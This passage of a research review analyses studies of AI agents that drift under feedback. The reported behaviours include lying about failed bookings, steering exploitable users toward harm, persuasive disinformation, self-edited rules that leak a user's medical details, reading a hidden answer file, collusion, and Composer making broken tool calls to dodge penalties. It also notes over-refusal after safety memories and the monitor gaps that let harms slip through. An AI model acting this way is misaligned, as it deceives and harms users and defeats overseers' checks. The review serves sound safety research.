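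In the booking setting, users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls this a temporary loan and advises her to monitor the inventory closely.

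### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population, because it is not plausible that every user would reward bad advice. Each user came with a short profile. Users whose profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful replies, while users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy scores best because harmful advice to the other 98% would lower the ratings.

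An operator who samples conversations could easily miss this. If an agent harms every member of a 2% minority and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 20 random transcripts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation.

The chatbot could target exploitable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one variation, these users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the chatbot learned to target them even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart by how the conversation went. It was less accurate in this case, and about 75% of conversations with exploitable users became harmful, as did 20% of those with other users. Deleting sensitive details from user profiles would therefore not prevent targeting, because the chatbot can use any detail that predicts who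 rewards harmful replies.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Scores often barely moved after training, even for chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users. When only 2% of the training users were exploitable, scores no longer differed from the untrained model's. Yet the bad behaviour did spread beyond the training setting. The chatbot trained to advise on actions also lied consistently about bookings, which it had never seen in training. The tests missed this behaviour because they contained neither the situations nor the user profiles that triggered it. Williams and colleagues recommend checking outputs on the same kinds of conversation the agent was trained on, which an outside evaluator usually cannot do.

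The researchers also asked a chatbot trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The training had never included written reasoning, but the reasoning still changed to fit the behaviour that training had rewarded. An operator who asks such an agent to explain its messages would probably get a sincere-sounding defence of them.

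### Two remedies, and what the judge missed

The first remedy mixed conventional safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so an operator relying on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second was a filter in which the language model GPT-4o-mini judged each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a generic prompt, a prompt with a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

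In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool calls and was told that users could not see them and that hiding an error was deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who changes their mind never asks about the ticket, so the failure never comes up. That user may never find out that the doubt about the weather was needless, whereas a traveller with a false confirmation finds out at the airport.

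This is the expected result of selection, because a filtered loop keeps conversations that both please the user and pass the judge. If honest replies get poor ratings, the highest-rated conversations that pass will tend to be ones whose harm the judge cannot detect, and training makes those more common. The same selection pressure applies to any acceptance test that an agent faces repeatedly.

Filtering failed in a different way in the therapy and political settings. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were borderline at worst, but the chatbot still learned to produce plainly harmful replies. Apparently it generalized from the borderline examples to replies more harmful than any of them. A better judge would help with the booking problem, but it isn't clear that it would help here, because the judge's individual decisions were mostly right.

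### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over an audience in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive while staying faithful to the product description, biography or article.

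For each of 1,024 items per market, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, gave their thoughts on both and chose one. Each had a short biography from a dataset of personas, one of which is recognisably Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then compared two ways of learning from the choices:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it.
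- *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member wrote about the two messages.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per market. El and Zou report an excess win rate, the share of comparisons won minus 50%. In the social media market, text feedback gave Qwen an excess of 7.5 points, so the simulated users preferred its post to the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time. The other gains ranged from 0.08 points for Qwen's sales pitches with rejection fine-tuning to 6.3 points for Llama's sales pitches.

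The paper's summary misleadingly describes these figures as increases in sales, vote share and engagement. Every simulated shopper had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not change. A pitch that wins 56% of such contests might not persuade anyone who would otherwise have bought nothing.

El and Zou measured harm by asking GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about each message. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

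| Check | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
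| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The flagged share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell under both training methods even though the simulated users liked the trained model's posts more. The most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts.

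"Disinformation" here covers only numbers and quantitative claims that GPT-4o flagged as absent from the source text. In one example, the article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gives 80. The check would also flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere, and it would miss a false statement without a number. The populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back", which many human speechwriters also use.

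The summary also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the detailed results, the sales gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from training with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model.

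### How much low base rates matter

When few messages are harmful to begin with, a few more can produce a large percentage increase. The 57.1% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen is from about 9 pitches to 15, which could be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check and reported the spread, but the spread mostly reflects how inconsistently GPT-4o judged the messages. It doesn't show how much the results would vary with a new training run.

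A second set of experiments gives a better idea of the noise. El and Zou repeated the tests but replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so their rates should have been the same in both sets. But untrained Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in the first set and 2.70% in the second, and untrained Llama's was 7.78% in the first and 5.86% in the second. Against the second baseline, trained Qwen's 4.79% is a rise of 77%, and most of Llama's apparent improvement disappears.

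With the demographic audience, the models won by similar or larger margins on average, but the harms were less consistent. Populism rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou conclude that the effect on populism and misrepresentation is robust, while the effect on disinformation and unsafe encouragement depends on how they describe the audience. That seems right, though I think the effect on populism is much more robust than the effect on misrepresentation.

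A low rate can still matter to an operator who sends many messages. If Qwen's 3-point increase held over a million posts, about 31,000 more posts would contain figures that are not in their sources.

Flagged misrepresentation explains little of the gain in sales. With text feedback, Llama won about 56% of the sales contests, but GPT-4o flagged only three more pitches in 1,024 than before training. Even if all three had won every vote, they would account for less than a fifth of a point of the 5.9-point gain. So the flagged misrepresentation looks like a side effect of writing in a style that buyers prefer. This is partly encouraging, because an operator could remove those pitches and keep almost all of the gain. But the loop mostly rewarded something else, which may include milder exaggeration that the check did not flag. One trained model described a watch case as made from "high-quality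 materials", while the untrained model had made no claim about the materials.

### What real people preferred, and what persuaded them

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants saw pairs of pitches for 49 products and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 assumes that the choices were independent, but they came from only 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so the real uncertainty is greater. The test is good evidence that pitches that please simulated shoppers can also please real ones. It does not show that anyone would have bought more, or that participants would have kept their preference after learning which claims were false.

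Much larger experiments on people come from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with language models set up to change their minds on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group.

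They tried two ways of using earlier results to make a model more persuasive. They trained it to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling, the simpler of the two methods Gao and colleagues studied. With n = 12, it moves the policy by at most about 1.6 nats per reply.

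On two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, picking the reply predicted to be most persuasive from many candidates raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Imitating successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion but raised accuracy by 4.9 points. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Both methods learned from the same outcome, so the choice of method matters when designing a loop. Imitation is not reliably safe, however, because El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning is also a form of imitation and usually raised the harm rates.

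Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether false claims persuade people or merely accompany persuasion. When they told the 405-billion-parameter model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose instead with the number of claims that a fact-checker could check, by about 0.3 points per extra claim across different prompts. Asking for facts and evidence made OpenAI's GPT-4o more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The models may run short of good facts when they have to produce many.

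The number of claims explains only part of the gain, however. Choosing replies by predicted effect added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 15% of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, which the experiment doesn't identify.

Some of the same researchers later compared AI with expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Language models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, and raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional canvassers. The researchers had instructed the models to give plenty of information but had not tuned them on results. When they capped the AI's messages at about 50 words and slowed it to human writing speed, it was 4.2 points less persuasive and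 tied with debaters who had practised against it. An agent tuned on persuasion could therefore become much more persuasive just by writing more, which an operator can prevent by limiting message length.

### Asking for the rating after the outcome

In the booking experiment, the user rated the chatbot before finding out that there was no ticket. If ratings came later, lying would not earn a good rating. But waiting is slow and lets real people suffer the bad outcomes first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried simulating the outcome instead, in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

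Their main setting is a shop with three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant can see the full list, but the shopper has to ask about it. The shopper needs one feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may buy a product or nothing. The true utility U is:

- −1 if the product lacks what the shopper needs
- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product is suitable

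A shopper who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 gets 0.8.

Liang and colleagues explain the problem with immediate ratings by comparing two averages of U. Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation.

- Foresight: the average of U when s follows the shopper's beliefs, b(s | z)
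- Hindsight: the average of U when s follows a separate model of the world, P(s)

An immediate rating reflects foresight. The assistant's words affect z, which determines the shopper's beliefs, so the assistant can raise its rating by making the shopper too optimistic. In the hindsight version, P does not depend on what the assistant said. A false claim about resolution may still sell the television, but the shopper then learns from the simulated outcome that the feature is missing and gives a low rating.

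A large language model played the shopper and simulated the outcomes, and the assistants were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With immediate feedback, satisfaction climbed steadily while true utility fell below zero, so shoppers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The assistant told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the assistant correctly said that no television on offer had 8K. The results were the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In an online study with human participants, people who used the hindsight-trained assistant also made better choices and were more satisfied.

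For the invented renewal agent, simulating hindsight would mean showing a customer tomorrow's unchanged price before asking what they thought of the message about tonight's deadline. This is faster than waiting 60 days for refunds. But the simulation has to include whatever the agent might misrepresent, so it would not help with a claim that neither the customer nor the simulator ever checks.

If the simulator always overrates one brand, an assistant can earn higher ratings by steering shoppers toward that brand, and the loop will reinforce this behaviour. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model are tolerable because they don't depend on the assistant's words and so give it no reason to distort anything. That is true of the shopper's beliefs, but the argument doesn't cover this effect on the shopper's choices.

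### Simulated users and small models

Language models played the people in most of this work, which is the obvious objection to it. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably turn out to be enjoyable. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that the simulation only has to be right about a few people, because an agent could learn to give harmful replies even if only 2% of real users would reward them.

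Williams and colleagues cite as further support an experiment by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training a model on human evaluators' judgments taught it to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect real users to be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually knows something about its user and nothing about the evaluator.

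Ratings from actual users now give this argument some direct support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It focused on conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the users may have liked something else about the exchange. Still, training on these ratings would have pushed an agent toward such conversations, which is the incentive that Williams and colleagues had to assume.

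El and Zou answer the objection with their test with human participants, where the gain matched the simulated one. They acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm. They also suggest that simulated buyers may come to resemble real ones if people start using AI agents to shop for them.

The effect of model size is less clear. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested much larger models. On commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, choosing replies by predicted effect raised persuasion by only about 0.6 points on average. They suspect that these models give more uniform answers, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If so, a loop that selects among replies would find harmful messages more slowly,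 but this would not protect against harmful messages once training changes what the model writes.

Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they tried to optimise over conversations of up to ten turns, they found no clear increase in harm compared with one or two turns, which they attribute to unstable training.

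## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools

Retraining changed the weights of the models that flattered simulated users and oversold simulated televisions. An agent can also drift without any change to its weights, by editing its own instructions, memory or tools.

The drift often starts when an agent saves a lesson that was right for one job without recording the conditions that made it right. Suppose an insurer rejects a form because the member number is missing, and the agent makes a note to always include the number. The note helps with the next form, but it also leads the agent to disclose the number in its next email to a neighbour. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that success on a task is evidence that an update is useful, but not permission to use it more widely.

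An overgeneralized lesson is easy to confuse with metric gaming, because in both cases the agent saves whatever earned a good score. One way to tell them apart is to compare how the outcome metric scores a harmful reply and a harmless one in the situation where the harm occurs. If the harmful reply scores higher, the metric is at fault, and more experience will entrench the behaviour. If it scores lower, the agent has overgeneralized, and feedback from that situation should correct the lesson. If the two score the same, feedback will neither reinforce the harmful behaviour nor correct it.

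### A dinner note that disclosed a medical appointment

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for harm that comes from an agent's own updates. The agents are personal assistants to a fictional user, Alice Chen, with access to 89 files of her emails, calendars, bank records and health data. In one run, an agent based on the model Grok 4.3 added a rule to the file of standing instructions it reads before every task. The rule required the agent to disclose everything relevant without waiting to be asked whenever Alice mentioned a family handoff, a trip or anything similar, and to treat her health, financial and insurance details as shareable. This saves Alice from repeating herself if, for example, her father is helping to plan a trip.

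Alice later asked the agent to tell Bob Smith, a friend, that she might be late for dinner because of a morning commitment. The agent wrote to Bob that she had a well-woman exam at 10:30 and named the doctor and the clinic, when "a morning appointment" would have been enough. A copy of the agent that had never edited itself passed the same test.

However, Alice's request encouraged the agent to share more, because she asked for her "usual complete coordination note" in the family style, with the full context from her appointment details. In another test, an agent put a bank account number in a message about dinner, but the user had asked for the banking details. These cases are evidence that a saved rule can lead an agent to share information it would otherwise have withheld, but not that an agent will volunteer secrets nobody mentioned.

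The note to Bob looks like overgeneralization, since Das and colleagues designed every test so that an agent could complete it safely. Another of their agents, based on Kimi K2.5, came closer to gaming the metric. After failing a task, it saved a lesson to present reconstructed information confidently and leave out notes about missing evidence. It later drafted an email listing five commitments from a client workshop, which it had inferred from the attendees' roles and other context because it found no minutes. The agent seems to have learned to hide gaps because it was scored on completion.

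### Paired agents and a search for failures

SEABench has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of three update surfaces (instructions, memory, and tools or skills), four areas of work and four kinds of harm. The harms are privacy violations, carrying information or permissions into the wrong context, inventing facts, and weakening safeguards such as asking for approval.

Each sequence begins with five tasks during which the agent may edit itself. The outcome metric is task completion, as judged by a language model. The agent sees this feedback and gets up to three attempts. Five safety tests follow, with self-editing switched off. The judge also scores safety, but those scores are not part of the outcome metric and the agent never sees them.

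Das and colleagues ran the sequences with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for a total of 720 safety tests. They gave each test to the self-edited agent and to a paired agent that had not edited itself. The self-edited agents completed 47.2% of the tests and the paired agents 35.7%. But in 43.9% of the tests, the self-edited agents had safety failures that a judge attributed to their earlier updates, while the paired agents had none.

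The researchers searched for these failures, so neither safety figure measures how often they occur in ordinary use. For each sequence, they generated 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that the paired agent passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the self-edited agent would fail and the paired agent would pass. The zero therefore reflects how they chose the tests, and the 43.9% mostly measures how often the search succeeded. Like other red-teaming, the search can show that such failures exist and how they arise.

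A fairer comparison includes every version that the search tried. In 3,435 attempts each, the self-edited agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the paired, unchanged agents failed 833 times (24%). Only the self-edited agent failed on 514 versions, only the unchanged agent failed on 242, and both failed on 591. Self-editing raised the number of failures by about a third, and more than half of the self-edited agents' failures came on requests where the unchanged agent also failed.

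Das and colleagues report very small p-values for this difference, but many of the attempts are rewrites of the same test, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The program also steered its rewrites toward requests that only the self-edited agent would fail. The eight-point gap therefore probably overestimates the difference on ordinary tasks, though its direction is credible.

### Differences between instructions, memory and tools

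Tools and skills had the highest failure rate in the 720 selected tests, at 55.8%, against 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. A mistake in a tool is repeated every time the agent calls that tool. For example, one agent wrote a hiking-trip coordination tool that hid booking references only if the caller switched redaction on. In instruction files, a rule containing "always" or "all future" often took priority over the safety rules at the top. Memory failures often happened because the agent lost the detail of when or where a fact applied.

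The ranking may not hold for a particular model. Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0% of the memory tests, the highest rate for any combination of model and surface, and Grok 4.3 failed 18.8%, the lowest. Across all three surfaces, the failure rate was 60.8% for Kimi, 40.8% for Grok and 30.0% for Luna. Completion rose for every combination except Kimi with tools, where it fell by 12.5 points because the new tools were less useful outside the tasks that had prompted them.

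### What monitoring the agent's reasoning caught

Kimi K2.5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gives an operator a chance to intervene. Das and colleagues used a language model to find risky items, such as private details or unsupported claims, in 480 of these reasoning traces and track whether the agent later corrected them. At the end, 27.8% of the risky items were still active in the paired agents, compared with 46.6% in the self-edited agents.

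They then built a two-stage monitor. A classifier looks for suspicious patterns in the labelled trace, and a language model reads the trace to check whether the risk remains in the final plan. The monitor blocks a reply only when both scores are high enough. On 192 traces held back for testing, it caught 56 of 79 harmful replies (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

It caught 90.0% of the harmful replies that came from changed instructions and 88.9% of those from changed memory, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can be harmless even when the tool's code is at fault. The percentages imply the test included ten harmful replies from changed instructions, so the 90.0% figure is very uncertain.

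The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where harm should be much rarer than in traces chosen for their failures. If 1% of tasks led to harm, the same rates would produce about 71 correct alarms and 960 false ones per 10,000 tasks. The monitor also needs the full reasoning, but Grok's is encrypted and Luna provides only summaries. In those summaries, the share of active risks was slightly lower for the self-edited agents than for the paired ones.

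### Harmless experience that weakens refusals

Tests on fixed benchmarks avoid the problem of searching for failures. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. They tested seven models on benchmarks for web browsing and household robots. When the agents drew on a fixed memory built beforehand, every model carried out more harmful requests on every benchmark than it did without memories.

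Prompt length alone can change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra description of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests carried out on BrowserART, a web benchmark, for agents that updated their memories as they worked.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra description instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
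| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra description had little effect, so most of the rise must come from what the memories contain. The household results support the same conclusion but are noisier. Qwen3-235B's rate rose by only 2.6 points in the household results, while the extra description alone changed Claude's by 3.3 points.

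Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise in unsafe behaviour to memories that describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them. Retrieving more memories at once increased it further. But part of the rise reflects greater competence rather than lost caution. They read through household cases that had turned unsafe and found that in 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. In those cases, the agent had previously done no harm because it couldn't complete the task.

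Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger drop in refusals with a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing bugs from a standard software benchmark and wrote down strategies that had worked. With these notes, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases with the notes.

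Nobody had rewarded either group of agents for complying with harmful requests. They had learned to finish the job on tasks where that was right, and they carried the habit over to harmful requests.

Agents can make the same mistake with stored tools, by reusing them on tasks they don't suit. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Eight models were tested on 25 pairs of tasks, in which the agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in a security-sensitive one. The models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these cases, the stored tool itself had a vulnerability. Models also write insecure code when they start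 from scratch, so the rate cannot be attributed to reuse alone.

### A habit that lowered the agent's own reward

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents abandon what they learned in training once experience repeatedly rewards them for deviating. In the first experiment, agents could solve mathematics problems by writing code or by reasoning directly. The penalty was 0.7 units for writing code and 0.2 for reasoning directly, while a correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The agents solved easy problems, kept a record of their choices and rewards, and then faced hard problems.

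Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They had trained two of the Qwen versions to use code appropriately, with the standard methods DPO and GRPO. The table compares results on hard problems before the models were given any easy ones with results in the fifth and final round. The average reward is calculated from the reported rates and the payoffs above.

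| Model | Used code | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% | 1.13 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% | 2.31 → 2.19 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% | 2.62 → 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% | 2.47 → 1.97 |

Han and colleagues call this self-interested exploration, but all four agents ended up with less reward on hard problems. Writing code takes half a unit more off the reward than reasoning directly does. On an easy problem, writing code is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points, so skipping it usually makes sense. On a hard problem, a gain of 10 points is enough. The agents overgeneralized by carrying the habit of skipping code from easy problems to hard ones. The reward was sound, and seeing some hard problems along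 the way would probably have corrected the habit.

The training did not preserve the habit of using code. Both trained versions started more accurate than the untrained one and finished slightly less accurate. Accuracy also varied between rounds (the DPO version scored 43.3% at round two and 52.2% at round three), so only the general decline is reliable.

### When the saved lesson is a way to beat the score

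A model engages in *in-context reward hacking* when it exploits a flawed score by responding to feedback in its context, with no change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) traces the idea to 2024 work by Pan and colleagues. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent models often do this when they write code against incorrect tests. When a correct program fails an incorrect test, the model may break the program to pass the test instead of keeping it as it is.

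A bad instruction that an agent saves usually does more damage than a mistake in a single conversation, because it affects every later answer. Wahi describes a production system for finding defects, in which a language model judged the reasons given for each finding. After an automatic edit to the system's prompt made it copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the defect findings did not change. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the automatic editing process to delete correct compliance rules. Both cases are Wahi's own and no one has published an independent check, but the mechanism is simple enough to be believable.

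Shao and colleagues used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance to test whether agents would follow shortcuts recorded in memory. Each case gave the agent a list of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. On average across seven models, 71.8% of responses repeated the kind of action that had been rated well, at the expense of the user or the business, compared with none when the agents had no memories.

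These cases seem to be a mixture, though the paper groups them all as reward hacking at deployment. A service agent whose memory links refunds to high ratings may offer refunds to customers who never asked for them. Those customers would probably rate it highly too, so this is metric gaming. In a medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. It had carried over a response that had worked for other patients, but few people in this user's position would rate that response highly, so honest feedback would have counted against it.

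Shao and colleagues wrote these memories by hand, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often agents create one. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B accumulated its own memories and answered ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed, shortly after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This appears to be a single simulated history, so little can be concluded from the timing. But it shows that an agent with a memory can change after one event, whereas the invented renewal agent drifted over many updates.

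*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game. The agents remembered earlier games in the series and could open a folder containing a hidden file with the answer. Two models never read the file. The other three, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, started reading it on their own, often after several games, and then almost always read it again in later games.

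After reading the file once, the model has the file's location and evidence that using it works. This is a simpler explanation for the behaviour than addiction, which is how Roth and colleagues describe it. With only 20 series per model, it is also hard to separate the effect of one success from differences in how likely models are to cheat. Either way, reading the file in every game gives a better score, so more experience will not correct the behaviour.

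### How a habit spreads between agents

Agents that share a memory can learn from each other's successes. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues had eight agents choose simultaneously whether to collude. In one version, colluders gained 20% if at least four agents colluded and lost 20% if fewer did, while the other agents neither gained nor lost. Colluding therefore has a positive expected return if an agent estimates the chance of success at more than one half. After each round, all the agents saw everyone's choices and the outcome.

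The agents used Qwen3-8B, another small model. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the reported collusion rate was 76.8% for the original model, 57.1% for a version trained against colluding with DPO, and 35.7% for a version trained with GRPO. Collusion spread over the three rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing. In one game between GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

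This drift follows the reward, since successful colluders earned more. Watching others succeed changed what the agents expected, and training against collusion outweighed this only briefly. But the games are very simple. The payoffs are stated openly, there are only three rounds, and collusion harms no one outside the group, so the results are weak evidence of whether agents would collude against real customers.

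In a third experiment, two sides negotiated a number over six rounds, one trying to raise it and the other to lower it. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent's proposal left the number unchanged or moved it in the wrong direction for that agent. Many of these violations would look like ordinary compromise. They became more common over the rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen3-4B but stayed rare for a DPO-trained version. This last result is an exception to the paper's conclusion that such training offers little protection.

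### Correcting a saved lesson

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent how to treat its memories. Shao and colleagues instructed the agent to use past experiences only for reference and to decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and the rate of misleading shortcuts in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Zhao and colleagues instead added memories of refusing harmful requests. This largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse. They seem to have applied a lesson about harmful requests to harmless ones, which is the reverse of the original problem.

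An operator can also delete the bad lesson, which is easier when it is stored in a file than in weights. But the agent may already have summarized the lesson in another note, copied it into a tool or passed it to other agents. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing these copies, or on whether the behaviour returns once the agent starts learning again. To undo Alice's rule about family logistics, an operator would have to delete the rule and check whatever the agent wrote while following it.

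## Metric gaming in systems people use

Most of the agents described so far worked for simulated users or on benchmarks, but the coding model Composer works for real programmers. Its maker, Cursor, has described two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores without writing better code.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

In each round of training, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The loop is largely automatic. People design the reward and the tests, but nobody picks the changes to the weights, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each version.

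Cursor's model Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

Discarding examples with broken calls can encourage an agent to make them. Suppose a successful attempt scores +1 and a failed one −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call is discarded and scores nothing. Training makes low-scoring actions less likely, so honest attempts become less likely and other actions, such as broken calls, become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

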